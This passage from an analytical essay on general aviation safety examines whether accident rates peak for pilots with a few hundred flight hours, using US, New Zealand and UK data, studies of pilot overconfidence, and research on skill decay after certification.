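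The decline after 500 hours is harder to explain by how much pilots fly each year. If pilots without the rating had 8.5 accidents per 100,000 hours in every band, matching the 2015 curve would require them to fly about 34 hours a year at 100 total hours, 113 at 500, and only 48 at 2,000. But reaching 2,000 hours in under 13 years takes more than 150 hours a year. Some pilots with 2,000 hours may have cut back since, or logged some of their hours in the military. As a group they probably still fly more than pilots with 500 hours, but their accident rate per pilot is lower on both fitted curves. So the risk per hour probably falls between 500 and 2,000 hours, although the evidence comes from the part of the curve that Knecht trusted least.

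If yearly flying keeps rising with total hours, the risk per hour must peak earlier than the rate per pilot. *h* × λ is level at the top of Knecht's curve, so if *h* is still rising there, λ must already be falling. A peak in the per-pilot rate at 500 hours is therefore compatible with a per-hour peak inside Craig's band, and also with a per-hour risk that falls steadily from the first day after the test.

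For instrument-rated pilots, even the decline is ambiguous. Many of them fly for a living, and a pilot who joins an airline may add hundreds of hours a year while flying light aircraft less. That pilot moves quickly into the higher bands of total hours and has fewer chances to have an accident that Knecht's data would include. The rate per pilot would then fall across those bands even if private flying became no safer.

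To separate how much pilots fly from how dangerous each hour is, researchers would need at least two dated records of each pilot's total hours, which Knecht said they rarely have. Knecht and Smith recommended that the FAA use its medical form to collect hours flown in the past 12 months, and that the NTSB use the FAA's pilot identification numbers so that researchers can match accidents to pilots. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has concluded that limitations in national data on flight activity rule out a confident assessment of general aviation safety.

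## Accident rates per hour flown, and findings outside the United States

In a 1983 report, Richard Golaszewski calculated accident rates per hour for pilots grouped by total hours, recent flying and age. He found that the rate falls as total hours rise, starting from his lowest band, with no killing zone. But his first two bands run from 0 to 100 hours and from 101 to 500, so most of Craig's zone lies inside the second, which could easily hide a peak.

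The FAA cared about this work mainly because airline pilots then had to retire at 60, and Golaszewski's study was a main defense of that rule. *Age 60 Study, Part III* (Kay, Hillman and colleagues, 1994) repeated and extended his study for the FAA, and its appendix gives his figures next to the new ones.

### How the two studies estimated hours flown

Golaszewski took accidents from NTSB records for 1976 to 1980. Like Knecht, he took hours flown from medical forms, on which pilots report their total flight hours and their hours in the past six months. Airline captains needed a first-class medical certificate, renewed every six months. Commercial pilots needed at least a second-class certificate, renewed yearly. Private and student pilots needed a third-class certificate, which then lasted two years.

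Kay and colleagues converted these reports to yearly totals by doubling the six-month figure. They then halved the result for first-class holders, who reported twice a year, and doubled it again for third-class holders, because each of their reports had to cover two years. A private pilot who reported 20 hours in the past six months therefore added 80 hours to the denominator, and a 5-hour error on the form became a 20-hour error.

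For their main analyses, Kay and colleagues combined FAA and NTSB files for 1976 to 1988. They left out 1986 because the FAA had lost many of that year's medical records. This left 36,341 accidents and almost 4 million medical records. The accident files before 1982 contained no pilot identifiers, so the researchers calculated these rates by dividing one group total by another, without following individual pilots.

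### Rates by total flight hours

The table covers 1976 to 1980 and includes pilots with any of the three classes of medical certificate. The first two columns of rates come from the appendix. The last two columns are calculated from the appendix's counts of pilots, hours and accidents, with each pilot counted once per year.

| Total flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours (Golaszewski) | Accidents per 100,000 hours (Kay and colleagues) | Hours each pilot flew per year | Accidents per 1,000 pilots per year |
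|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 26 | 3.4 |
| 101–500 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 68 | 7.5 |
| 501–1,000 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 131 | 10.8 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 292 | 16.6 |
| Over 5,000 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 547 | 12.1 |

For the same pilots and accidents, the rate per hour falls in every band, while the rate per pilot rises nearly fivefold and then drops. The rate per pilot rises because pilots with more total hours also fly much more each year. This effect is real and large, and it could produce a peak in Knecht's rates per pilot. These figures don't prove that it produced his peak, since his sample was newer and included only serious and fatal accidents.

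Golaszewski's rates are higher than those in Kay and colleagues' replication because he kept accidents in which the pilot's recent hours were unknown. They dropped these, which removed 2,137 of his 20,238 accidents. The share removed was between 10 and 11.5 percent in every band, so the choice hardly affects the shape of the decline.

The 1982 FAA finding that Salvatore and colleagues cite may not be the evidence of a peak in total hours that it seems to be. The FAA found a higher accident rate among young private pilots from 101 hours than among those with 51 to 100. Golaszewski uses a 51-to-100 band, followed by one starting at 101, for hours flown in the past year but not for total hours. If the FAA used the same bands, its finding compares pilots by how much they had flown recently.

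### Professionals and pilots who rarely fly

Kay and colleagues objected to combining the medical classes. First-class holders had few accidents and flew a great many hours, so a band's accident rate depends heavily on how many of them it contains. The share of professionals presumably grows with total hours, which would lower the rate across the bands even if no individual pilot became safer.

There is some evidence that this happened at the top of the table. Kay and colleagues compared first-class holders with 2,000 to 5,000 hours, 5,000 to 10,000, and more than 10,000, and found that total flight hours had no effect on the accident rate. The drop from 5.7 to 2.2 above 5,000 hours therefore probably has more to do with which pilots are in that band than with what they learned there.

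Dividing the same accidents by both total and recent hours complicates the decline further. These are the replication's rates per 100,000 hours:

| Hours flown in the past year | Up to 1,000 total hours | More than 1,000 total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 13.9 | 30.5 |
| More than 50 | 9.4 | 3.5 |

Among pilots who flew more than 50 hours a year, the more experienced group had a much lower accident rate than the less experienced group, but among those who flew less, its rate was more than twice as high.

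The figure of 30.5 is easily distorted by misclassified accidents. Kay and colleagues estimated an accident pilot's yearly flying from the 90 days before the accident, and everyone else's from the six months before a medical exam. Someone who normally flies 150 hours a year but crashes after a quiet winter could be counted as a pilot who rarely flies, while their hours are counted with those of pilots who fly more. Experienced pilots who rarely flew made up only about 1 percent of the hours flown by experienced pilots, so a few misclassified accidents could raise their rate substantially. If 450 of the 8,100 accidents among experienced pilots were wrongly assigned to those who rarely flew, that group's true rate would be about 10.

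### Holders of third-class medical certificates

Third-class holders are the group closest to private pilots in these data. Of those who had accidents from 1976 to 1988, 75 percent were private pilots and 19 percent were students. Nearly all their accidents happened on flights under Part 91, so the accidents and the hours come from much the same kind of flying.

Kay and colleagues sorted these pilots mainly by age, but also gave separate figures for those with more than 500 total hours and more than 50 hours in the past year. Subtracting that group from the whole gives a rate for everyone else. All rates below are accidents per 100,000 hours.

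| Age | All third-class holders | More than 500 total and 50 recent hours | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| 35–39 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 40–44 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| 45–49 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| 50–54 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| 55–59 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| 60–64 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| 65–69 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 14.8 |

Across all these ages, the experienced and active pilots had 6.4 accidents per 100,000 hours and everyone else had 13.4. The gap appears in every age group, so it is hard to explain by age. This is the best evidence here that private pilots have fewer accidents per hour once they have 500 hours and keep flying. The comparison can't separate the effect of total hours from that of recent flying, because pilots in the experienced and active group had to meet both conditions.

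The last column also hardly changes with age. Much of the apparent benefit of being older arises because the experienced and active pilots fly a larger share of the hours in older age groups. They flew 19 percent of the hours at ages 30 to 34 and 64 percent at ages 60 to 64.

None of this shows whether the rate rises before it falls, because the last column groups everyone inside Craig's zone with students, pilots who had just passed 350 hours, and very experienced pilots who had nearly stopped flying.

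### Errors in the reported hours

If every pilot overstated their hours by 20 percent, all the rates would be too low, but any peak would stay where it was. Only errors that vary with experience can create or hide a peak. Several errors do vary this way, and they don't all bias the rates in the same direction.

The difference that matters most for the killing zone involves beginners. Kay and colleagues dropped every medical form that listed zero recent hours or zero total hours, and warned that a zero could mean either no flying or a missing answer. Golaszewski kept such pilots in his counts, but they added almost nothing to the hours he counted. They seem to account for about 839,000 of the yearly pilot counts in his 0-to-100-hour band, roughly half, and about 201,000 in the next band.

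Some of these people were surely students who took a medical exam before they had flown much and then spent the next two years learning to fly. The rate could include their accidents but not their hours, which would make it too high in the first band and could hide a rise after it.

In the replication's figures, the rate falls from 12.8 in the first band to 10.9 in the second. If each pilot recorded with zero hours really flew about five hours a year, the two rates would be equal. If each flew ten, the rate would rise from 9.1 in the first band to 10.4 in the second. Random variation is a much smaller problem, because the first band has 2,637 accidents and its rate would vary by only about 2 percent.

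An opposite error arises because all the hours estimated from a form go into the band the pilot was in at the exam. A student with 60 total hours who reported 40 in the past six months added 160 hours to the first band, although most of that flying took place after the student had passed 100 hours. This makes the first band's rate too low and the second band's too high. The published totals don't show which error was larger, so the small drop between the first two bands is weak evidence against a killing zone. The zeros affect the later declines less, because they are much rarer above 500 hours.

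Kay and colleagues also criticized Golaszewski for counting accidents by pilots whose medical certificates had lapsed. Those pilots no longer filled out forms, so their hours were missing too. This would distort the comparison between bands if lapsed pilots were more common in some of them.

Including hours from another kind of flying can also make an accident rate too low. *Methodological Issues in the Study of Airplane Accident Rates by Pilot Age* (Broach, 2004) gives an example with 100 accidents in 25 million hours, or 0.400 per 100,000 hours. If pilots outside the group being studied add 10 percent more hours but no accidents, the rate drops to about 0.363, even though the group is no safer. Airline hours lower the measured risk of private flying in the same way. From 1983 to 1988, only 3 percent of accidents among holders of first-class medical certificates happened on airline flights,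 while 71 percent happened under Part 91, but the medical forms don't separate hours by type of flying.

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on which pilots it includes. An FAA study of professional pilots with airline transport certificates and first-class medicals found no significant difference in accident rates between ages 55–59 and 60–63. Broach, Joseph and Schroeder (2003), in *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 4*, added pilots with commercial certificates and second-class medicals and found a significant difference, with 0.27 accidents per 100,000 hours at ages 55–59 and 0.52 at ages 60–63. This wider group had many more accidents in small aircraft, so the type of flying may explain part of the change in result.

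Interviewing pilots at airports has its own bias. It overstates typical flying, because pilots who fly often are more likely to be landing when an interviewer is there. Salvatore and colleagues used interviews with 3,440 pilots who had just landed at 93 randomly chosen airports. The private pilots among them averaged 40 hours in 90 days, or about 160 hours a year, more than twice what Knecht's pilots without instrument ratings flew.

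Even perfect records of flight hours would not show how many landings each hour included. Kay and colleagues cite a study of corporate flying in which 47 percent of accidents happened during landing, which took up 3 percent of flight time. A student practicing circuits may land several times an hour, while an experienced pilot on a trip may land once in three hours. The accident rate per hour could fall with experience partly because flights get longer. Accident reports have a field for recent landings, but reports on third-class holders from 1983 to 1988 gave a figure for day landings only 15 percent of the time and for night landings 33 percent of the time.

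### New Zealand and the United Kingdom

*New Zealand Fixed Wing Aviation Accidents* (Wackrow, 2005), the country's official review, seems at first to support a wider killing zone. It examined 461 airplane accidents from 1995 to 2004, 55 of them fatal, and concluded that pilots with 200 to 2,000 hours were more likely than others to have an accident. The review leaves out microlights, gliders and amateur-built aircraft.

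The breakdown by experience gives accident counts for bands of unequal width. The band from 200 to 499 hours had the most accidents and the band from 50 to 99 had few, but the 200 to 499 band is six times as wide. The range from 200 to 2,000 hours is nine times as wide as the range below 200. As with Craig's counts, a larger number of accidents between 200 and 2,000 hours can't show that flying was more dangerous in that range.

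The accident pilots most often held a commercial license, and agricultural and passenger flights both had many accidents, so the pilots weren't mainly weekend flyers. Pilots building hours toward a commercial license, or starting work as junior professionals, would do a lot of flying in this range. New Zealand pilots may also lose their supervision at about the same stage, so the timing could have more than one cause.

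Wackrow himself concluded that total flight time was "not a good indicator of safety risk", which is hard to reconcile with singling out 200 to 2,000 hours. He considered time on the aircraft type a better guide, with more time associated with lower risk.

New Zealand does have overall rates per hour, averaging 8.9 accidents per 100,000 hours, 1.1 of them fatal. Private flights had both the most accidents and the highest rate, and solo training had nearly twice the rate of training with an instructor aboard. To calculate rates by experience level, a researcher would also need to know how many hours pilots at each level fly. O'Hare and Chalmers published a survey of New Zealand pilots in 1999 that set out to measure flying activity, so collecting such data is at least possible. But the country is small and had only 2 to 10 fatal airplane accidents a year in this period, so a peak in fatal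 accidents would be hard to see even with perfect data on hours.

*UK General Aviation Accidents* (Taylor, 2014) compared 1,007 accident reports from 2005 to 2011, including 55 fatal accidents, with a survey of British pilots about their experience. The pilots who had accidents had more total hours than the surveyed pilots but fewer hours on the type of aircraft they were flying.

People who fly more have more chances to have an accident and also build up more total hours, so a high average number of hours among pilots who had accidents doesn't show that experience makes pilots more dangerous. It also doesn't rule out a killing zone, because an average doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A few airline pilots with many thousands of hours can raise the average a lot even if accidents peak at 200 hours.

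The finding about aircraft type is harder to explain by exposure. Pilots who fly more should gain hours on type as well as total hours, so exposure alone would tend to make accident pilots more experienced on type. Taylor found that they were less experienced on type, and Wackrow's conclusion about time on type agrees. Total flight hours may therefore hide relevant inexperience, such as that of a pilot with 1,000 hours who has just bought an unfamiliar airplane.

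Both parts of Taylor's result depend on who answered the survey. He recruited pilots partly by writing to flying clubs and schools, whose members may be less experienced than British pilots as a whole. An American study, *Comparative Analysis of Accident and Non-Accident Pilots* (Ison, 2015), has a similar weakness. It compared 19,821 accident cases with 1,829 pilots recruited through aviation websites, and such volunteers may not fly like other pilots.

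### What a peak in the rate per hour would have to look like

To show a killing zone in accident rates per hour flown, a study would need to count private pilots separately from students and professionals, and group them into narrow bands of total flight hours, from the practical test to at least 500 hours. It would have to divide the accidents in each band by the hours those pilots flew while in that band. The rate would then have to rise after the test and fall later, by more than chance or errors in the hours could explain.

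Golaszewski and Kay and colleagues come closest, and they found no rise. But the average for their second band, 101 to 500 hours, could easily hide one. If pilots had 14 accidents per 100,000 hours in the first half of the flying in that band and 7.8 in the second half, the average would still be 10.9, but the rate would peak just above 100 hours, inside Craig's zone.

These studies also count all accidents, most of which aren't fatal, while Craig's original claim was about deaths. New pilots might damage many airplanes while learning to land and then, a hundred hours later, have fewer accidents but worse ones. In that case, the rate for all accidents could fall from the start while the rate for fatal accidents rose and then fell.

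Testing that would take a lot of data. Craig's count for 2012 to 2021 has roughly 26 fatal accidents per 50-hour band, which is too few for fine comparisons. Even with exact hours flown, two neighboring bands of that size would have to differ by more than half for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Broach and colleagues, like Knecht and Smith, recommended a shared pilot identifier, and also suggested asking pilots to report takeoffs, landings and the share of their hours flown under each set of rules. Those changes would improve the denominator of the accident rate, but researchers would probably still have to combine many years of accidents.

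There is fairly good evidence that the accident rate per hour flown declines after about 500 flight hours, at least among private pilots who keep flying. It is still unclear whether the rate rises before then.

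## The explanation that confidence outruns skill

Craig attributes the killing zone to new pilots' inexperience and unearned confidence. Inexperience alone can't produce a peak, because pilots have the least experience at the start. Something would have to make a pilot with 200 hours more likely to crash than the same pilot with 70, and confidence is the usual candidate. The full argument has four premises:

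1. After the practical test, pilots' confidence grows faster than their ability.
2. The gap between the two is widest at a few hundred flight hours.
3. The gap leads pilots into flights that they can't handle.
4. Further experience closes the gap.

To see what these premises imply, imagine rating the difficulty of every flight from 0 to 100. Let *s* be the hardest flight a pilot can handle, and *c* the hardest flight the pilot believes they can handle. The pilot copes with anything up to *s* and turns down anything above *c*, so the dangerous flights are those whose difficulty *d* lies between the two:

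s < d ≤ c

Suppose *s* is 30 and *c* is 35 at 70 hours, 45 and 65 at 200 hours, and 75 and 80 at 1,000 hours. The pilot improves throughout, yet the dangerous range widens from 5 points to 20 before narrowing to 5. If *c* were always 20 points above *s*, the pilot would be overconfident at every stage, but there would be no peak. The explanation therefore requires evidence that pilots' calibration, the match between *c* and *s*, gets worse and then better, not just that pilots are overconfident.

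### Four reasons for flying into cloud

Much of the relevant research is about visual flight into cloud, which is uncommon but often fatal. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) found that it accounted for 2.5 percent of general aviation accidents and about 11 percent of deaths from 1990 to 1997.

Craig's explanation clearly fits an overconfident pilot, who sees the weather correctly but overrates their ability to deal with it. Three other kinds of pilot can have the same kind of accident, but the explanation doesn't clearly fit them. One misjudges the visibility and doesn't recognize the hazard. Another understands the danger but carries on because they want to get home. A third could fly by instruments for a few minutes on the day of the practical test but has since lost the skill.

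In *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, Hunter (2002) tried to separate pilots who don't see a risk from those who accept it. He defined risk perception as recognizing the risk in a situation, which includes judging one's own abilities. Risk tolerance is how much risk someone will accept, which can vary with the goal. He cited a survey in which pilots were willing to take more risk to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

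About 400 visitors to an FAA-sponsored website completed all of Hunter's tests. Those with poorer risk perception reported a slightly higher number of hazardous events in their own flying, while risk tolerance was not significantly related to them. Hunter concluded that accident risk depends more on the skills needed to perceive risk than on personality. However, he offered prizes for high scores on the risk tolerance exercises, which may have changed how people played them. His results also can't separate overconfidence from misreading the weather, because both count as poor risk perception.

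Ison describes a 2012 study by Wiggins and others of 251 pilots who had entered cloud or poor visibility while trying to fly visually, some by accident and some on purpose. Both groups scored similarly on risk perception, so the pilots who went in deliberately don't seem to have been less aware of risk than the others.

### How highly pilots rate themselves

There is fairly good evidence that pilots are too optimistic. Hunter reports that pilots in David O'Hare's 1990 questionnaire study substantially underestimated both the risk of general aviation compared with other activities and their own chance of an accident. They attributed 57 percent of accidents to pilots, when the true figure was about 80 percent. They also rated their own skill and judgment as better than average.

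In *Optimistic and ability biases in pilots' decisions and perceptions of risk*, Wilson and Fallshore (2001) surveyed 57 pilots in a university training program and 103 general aviation pilots at two FAA safety seminars, asking specifically about flying into cloud. The pilots were too optimistic about their chances of an accident after flying into cloud unintentionally, and overconfident about their ability both to avoid cloud and to fly out of it. This is direct evidence of the kind of confidence that could get a pilot killed. But the finding applies to the group as a whole, and some people who attend safety seminars may be right to think themselves safer than most.

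Craig calls the problem the "attitude of invulnerability", the belief that accidents happen only to pilots who are less sharp or less well prepared. It is one of five hazardous attitudes on an FAA list. Hunter cites a 1984 study by Lester and Bombaci in which pilots chose among five explanations for why they might do something risky in an airplane, and 43 percent chose the one that expressed invulnerability.

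Highly trained pilots are optimistic too. Shalvi, Holland and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 47 F-16 airmen, who tended to rate their flying ability and judgment as above average and their risk-taking as below average. Pilots overrated their ability more than navigators did. If pilots are overconfident at every level of training, overconfidence may cause many accidents without causing the peak at a few hundred hours.

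### Simulated flights into worsening weather

Wiegmann and Goh tested whether confidence affects what pilots do. They recruited 32 pilots from the University of Illinois's training program who had no instrument rating and between 30 and 259 hours of visual flying. Twenty were still students. Each flew a simulated Cessna 172 on a cross-country flight of about an hour. After 45 minutes, the researchers cut the visibility from 5 miles to 2 and lowered the cloud base from 5,000 feet above sea level to 1,500, which put conditions below the legal minimum for visual flight. Five minutes later, 22 pilots were still flying toward their destination and 10 had chosen to divert.

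| Average answers | Continued | Diverted | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own skill and judgment (1 to 7, where 4 is average) | 4.64 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Overestimate of visibility, in nautical miles | 1.41 | 0 | Yes |
| Estimated share of accidents caused by weather | 34% | 50% | Yes |
| Willingness to take risks (1 to 7) | 3.85 | 3.35 | No |
| How often they take risks (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.50 | No |

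The pilots who continued thought more highly of themselves, which supports the premise that confidence leads pilots into flights they can't handle. But their estimates of visibility distinguished them more clearly from the pilots who diverted. On average they estimated visibility at about 3.4 miles, when it was actually 2. Wiegmann and Goh suggest that they may not have realized conditions were below the legal minimum. A pilot who makes that mistake has misread the weather and isn't necessarily overconfident about flying in cloud.

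A statistical rule that combined visibility estimates, self-rated skill and self-reported frequency of risk-taking classified 87 percent of the pilots correctly, but guessing that everyone continued would have been right 69 percent of the time. The rule would probably do worse with new pilots because it was fitted to so few.

The timing of the measurements is also a problem. Pilots estimated the visibility after the simulation had ended, and their scores for skill and judgment are averages of answers given before and after the flight. Those who had flown on may have remembered better weather, or claimed more ability, partly because of that choice.

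*Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument Meteorological Conditions*, a journal article by Goh and Wiegmann (2001), reports that the pilots who continued and those who diverted had similar flight hours. The experiment therefore offers no sign that pilots become more likely to press on as they build hours. It is only weak evidence against such a change, though, because half of the pilots had fewer than about 80 hours and a sample of 32 could easily miss a moderate effect.

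*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (2002), a later simulator study by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, did find an effect of experience. Pilots met bad weather either early or late in a flight, and those with more flight experience turned back sooner. Pilots who met the weather early flew further into it and thought conditions were better than the late group did. If pilots had continued mainly because of the time and effort they had already spent on the trip, the late group should have flown further. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that poor assessment of the weather and lack of experience at least partly explained why pilots flew on into bad weather.

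This supports the idea that experience eventually makes pilots safer, but not that accidents peak at a few hundred hours, because a steady decline in risk with experience would make the least experienced pilots the most dangerous.

*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. Thirty-six licensed pilots each made two simulated flights, and they broke the rules for visual flying on 42 percent of the flights. On a coastal route with worsening weather, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue. Those who continued tolerated more risk than the others and tended to be more active and better qualified. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience cures overconfidence, although some of these pilots may have been better able to handle the weather they flew into.

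Age may matter more than hours. Ison reports that Drinkwater and Molesworth found in 2010 that pilots didn't differ significantly in experience or on several risk measures, including self-confidence, but that younger pilots were more willing to descend in deteriorating weather in a simulated flight.

All these experiments share the weakness that pilots in a simulator face no real danger. In *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, Udo-Imeh points out that nearly all work on experience and accident risk in bad weather has used simulators, and that applying the results to real flights is risky.

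### Whether the gap is widest at a few hundred hours

Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, could plausibly make confidence grow too fast. It worries the researchers Walmsley and Gilbey, whose experiments The Psychologist describes. A pilot who flies in unwise weather without an accident may decide that the choice was good and discount the risk more the next time. If, for example, one such flight in 200 ended in an accident, a pilot who made 20 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, and might conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

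But outcome bias doesn't explain why the gap between confidence and skill should close, because pilots can go on being lucky after 1,000 hours. The expert pilots in Walmsley and Gilbey's experiments made no better decisions than the rest. Zero risk theory, a theory of driving that Hunter describes, has the same problem. It holds that people grow more confident with experience until they feel no risk, which would make overconfidence worse with every hour unless skill improved as fast.

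Another popular explanation is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves most. AIN's *Single-pilot Ops and Lemon Juice* (2024) applies it to pilots who take off into thunderstorms or attempt hazardous landing maneuvers. On its own, however, the effect would suggest that students have the widest gap between confidence and skill, since they have the least skill.

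Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018) fits Craig's idea better. In their experiments, people learned to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms. The learners weren't overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose quickly above their accuracy. Their confidence then leveled off while accuracy improved, and later began to rise again. Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern by age in surveys of financial knowledge. None of their six studies tested pilots, and it is unclear whether a few diagnoses correspond to 5 flight hours or 300.

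Studies that compare pilots by total hours haven't found the pattern either. Ison cites a 2008 study by Pauley and others that gave pilots a questionnaire on hazardous events and used reaction-time tests to measure their attitudes to risk and their anxiety. Flight time had weak, non-significant correlations with hazardous events and attitudes to risk, and zero correlation with anxiety.

In 2011, Hunter and others surveyed 364 pilots and compared those who had flown into bad weather, those who had come near it and those who had done neither. According to Ison, the three groups did not differ reliably in total hours (p = .27) or risk perception (p = .77). Pilots who had stayed away from bad weather were older and scored higher for judgment. The comparison does not adjust for how much each pilot had flown, so experienced pilots may fly into bad weather less often per hour.

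These results don't support a peak in overconfidence, but they don't rule one out. A correlation can miss a rise followed by a fall, as can the straight line that Knecht and Smith first tried to fit to accidents. Similar averages can also hide a peak.

A proper test of this explanation needs pilots from at least three levels of experience. In *Expertise in Aeronautical Weather-Related Decision Making*, Wiggins and O'Hare compared inexperienced, intermediate and experienced pilots on six simulated flights. But they studied how the pilots searched for information and made decisions, which can't show whether the intermediate group overestimated its ability the most.

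### Experienced pilots who choose more risk

A study of helicopter pilots gives some support to the last premise, that experience closes the gap. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared expert pilots with candidate pilots of similar backgrounds. The experts' ranking of risks was closer to how often the events happened. But pilots with more flight hours were more inclined to take risks in the situations they were shown.

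Better knowledge of risk therefore didn't make these pilots more cautious. Thomson and colleagues suggested that experienced pilots may become overconfident because they perform better. The pilots may instead have chosen harder options because they could handle them. On the difficulty scale, flight hours had raised *c*, but without a measure of *s* there is no way to tell whether the gap had grown.

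Avcıoğlu's Turkish thesis, *Öğretmen Pilotların ve Pilot Adaylarının Helikopter Operasyonlarıyla İlgili Risk Algılamaları* (2002), also found that experienced helicopter pilots were more prone to take risks voluntarily. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because Avcıoğlu co-wrote the 2004 article and Önkal supervised the thesis. The thesis concludes that experts and non-experts differ little in how risky they judge situations to be, whereas the article emphasizes their differences. The experts were instructors, so the findings can't show what happens to a private pilot between 50 and 350 hours.

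### Skill that fades after the test

The gap could also widen because skill falls while confidence stays the same. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) followed 42 FAA employees who had just earned private certificates. An examiner retested them on the same tasks in a Cessna 172. The 21 still available for the last check averaged 162 total hours by then, well inside Craig's band.

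The share of measurements outside the permitted limits rose by 33.5 percentage points over the two years, to 42.4 percent. These are the percentages that pilots got right on some of the tasks:

| Task | Practical test | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before takeoff | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Landing at an airport with a control tower | 94 | 68 | 65 | 54 |
| Flying at minimum controllable airspeed | 83 | 62 | 37 | 39 |
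| Turning around by instruments alone | 90 | 79 | 63 | 52 |
| Recovering from an unusual attitude by instruments alone | 97 | 66 | 70 | 66 |

A visual pilot who accidentally flies into cloud needs to turn around by instruments. Someone who remembers doing this well on the practical test may be overconfident two years later because their skill has faded while their confidence has stayed the same. The pilots did best on the checks before takeoff, for which they could use a checklist.

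Knowledge also faded, with average scores on a written test falling from 91.5 to 82.2 percent in eight months. Casner, Heraldez and Jones later gave 60 pilots ten questions from the FAA's private pilot knowledge test, and the pilots averaged 74.8 percent.

Most of the loss in flying skill came early, except among pilots who kept training. In the first eight months, error rates rose by 5.8 points among pilots who took about 40 hours of instrument training and by 26.6 points among those who took no further training. Such an early loss could make pilots more dangerous soon after the test, roughly where Craig's accident counts rise.

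But these FAA employees were unusual in that they rarely flew except in formal training, and by the last check they had gone an average of 157 days without flying. Pilots moving through Craig's band must be flying at least sometimes, and they probably learn a good deal from each hour. Childs and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hollister and others in which additional hours made more difference to skill at low totals than at high ones. Fading skill is therefore a better explanation for pilots who fly a few times a year than for those steadily building hours.

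*Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025) examines whether private pilots fly enough to keep their skills. Slow flight matters because a pilot who stalls close to the ground, for instance while preparing to land, may not have enough height to recover. The rate of fatal accidents involving slow flight did not decline significantly between 2008 and 2019, while the rate of other fatal accidents fell. This doesn't show that skills had faded, and because the rates aren't broken down by total flight hours, they can't show whether accidents peak at a particular level of experience.

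The study also tracked 90 airplanes, each owned by one private pilot without an instrument rating, for eight months. Half flew 6 hours or less, and 24 didn't fly at all. Of the 74 airplanes that flew less than 51 hours and had published stall speeds, only 7 had a flight that included slow-flight practice. Some owners may have flown other airplanes or practiced in a simulator.

In a separate survey of 126 private pilots, 89 percent thought they flew enough to stay proficient. They reported a median of 60 hours a year. The study puts the amount needed at 77 hours, which only about a quarter of them reached. The 77-hour figure is shaky evidence of widespread overconfidence. It scales up the roughly 51 hours that one group in Childs and colleagues' research flew in eight months, which the study compares with a group that flew about 5. Comparing these two groups can't show where between 5 and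 51 hours skills begin to fade, and about 40 of the 51 hours were instrument training, which is unlike an ordinary weekend flight.

If these pilots were overconfident, they don't fit Craig's explanation very well. They had a median of 813 total hours and had held their certificates for a median of 20 years, so most of them had probably left the killing zone long before.

### Following the same pilots

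No study seems to have measured the same pilots' confidence and skill over several hundred flight hours. The closest is by Childs and colleagues, whose pilots rated their own proficiency around the practical test and again eight months later. At eight months, pilots' predictions of how well they would fly correlated .50 with their actual performance, and their ratings after landing correlated .69. Both correlations were significantly higher than at the practical test, even though skill had fallen. Pilots were less accurate about individual tasks, with an average correlation of .36, so they might have known that they were rusty without knowing what to practice.

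This improvement is the opposite of what the confidence argument seems to predict, but it is a limited test. A correlation shows only whether the pilots who rated themselves lower flew worse. It would still be perfect if every pilot had overrated themselves by the same large amount. Childs and colleagues also stopped collecting self-ratings after the eight-month check, when most of the pilots were still many hours short of 350.

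A better study would ask pilots to predict their score on a flight check and then fly it, every 50 hours from the practical test to about 500 hours. If Craig is right, the gap between predicted and actual scores should grow and then shrink. Without such measurements, the only reason to think the gap is widest at a few hundred hours is that accidents seem to peak there, which is the pattern the gap is supposed to explain.

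## The explanation that flights become harder after supervision ends

Pilots who judge their ability correctly can still become more likely to crash if they take on harder flights faster than they improve. Once they have a private pilot certificate, no instructor can veto their flights, and they may carry passengers, which often goes with longer trips, more night flying, more doubtful weather and perhaps a faster airplane. According to the NTSB's *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*, they then need a flight review only every 24 months, with one hour in the air and one on the ground.

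Either change can happen without the other. A new private pilot who only circles the home airfield on calm mornings is no longer subject to an instructor's veto but has taken on nothing harder. A student flying solo cross-country faces a harder flight but is still subject to the veto. Most accident data compare supervised pilots on easy flights with unsupervised pilots on hard ones, so it is difficult to tell which change matters more.

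### How risk can rise while skill improves

A pilot's overall risk per hour depends on how dangerous each type of flight is and how much of each type the pilot flies. If *p* is the share of hours spent on a type of flight and *r* is the risk per hour of that type, then for *n* types

overall risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

A pilot's mission mix is the share of flying spent on each type of flight. Practice lowers the risk of each type, but the pilot's overall risk can still rise if the mix shifts toward dangerous types. This invented example has only two types of flight, with rates in fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

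| | 50 hours | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on easy flights | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Risk on hard flights | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of hours on hard flights | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Overall risk if the hard share stayed at 5% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

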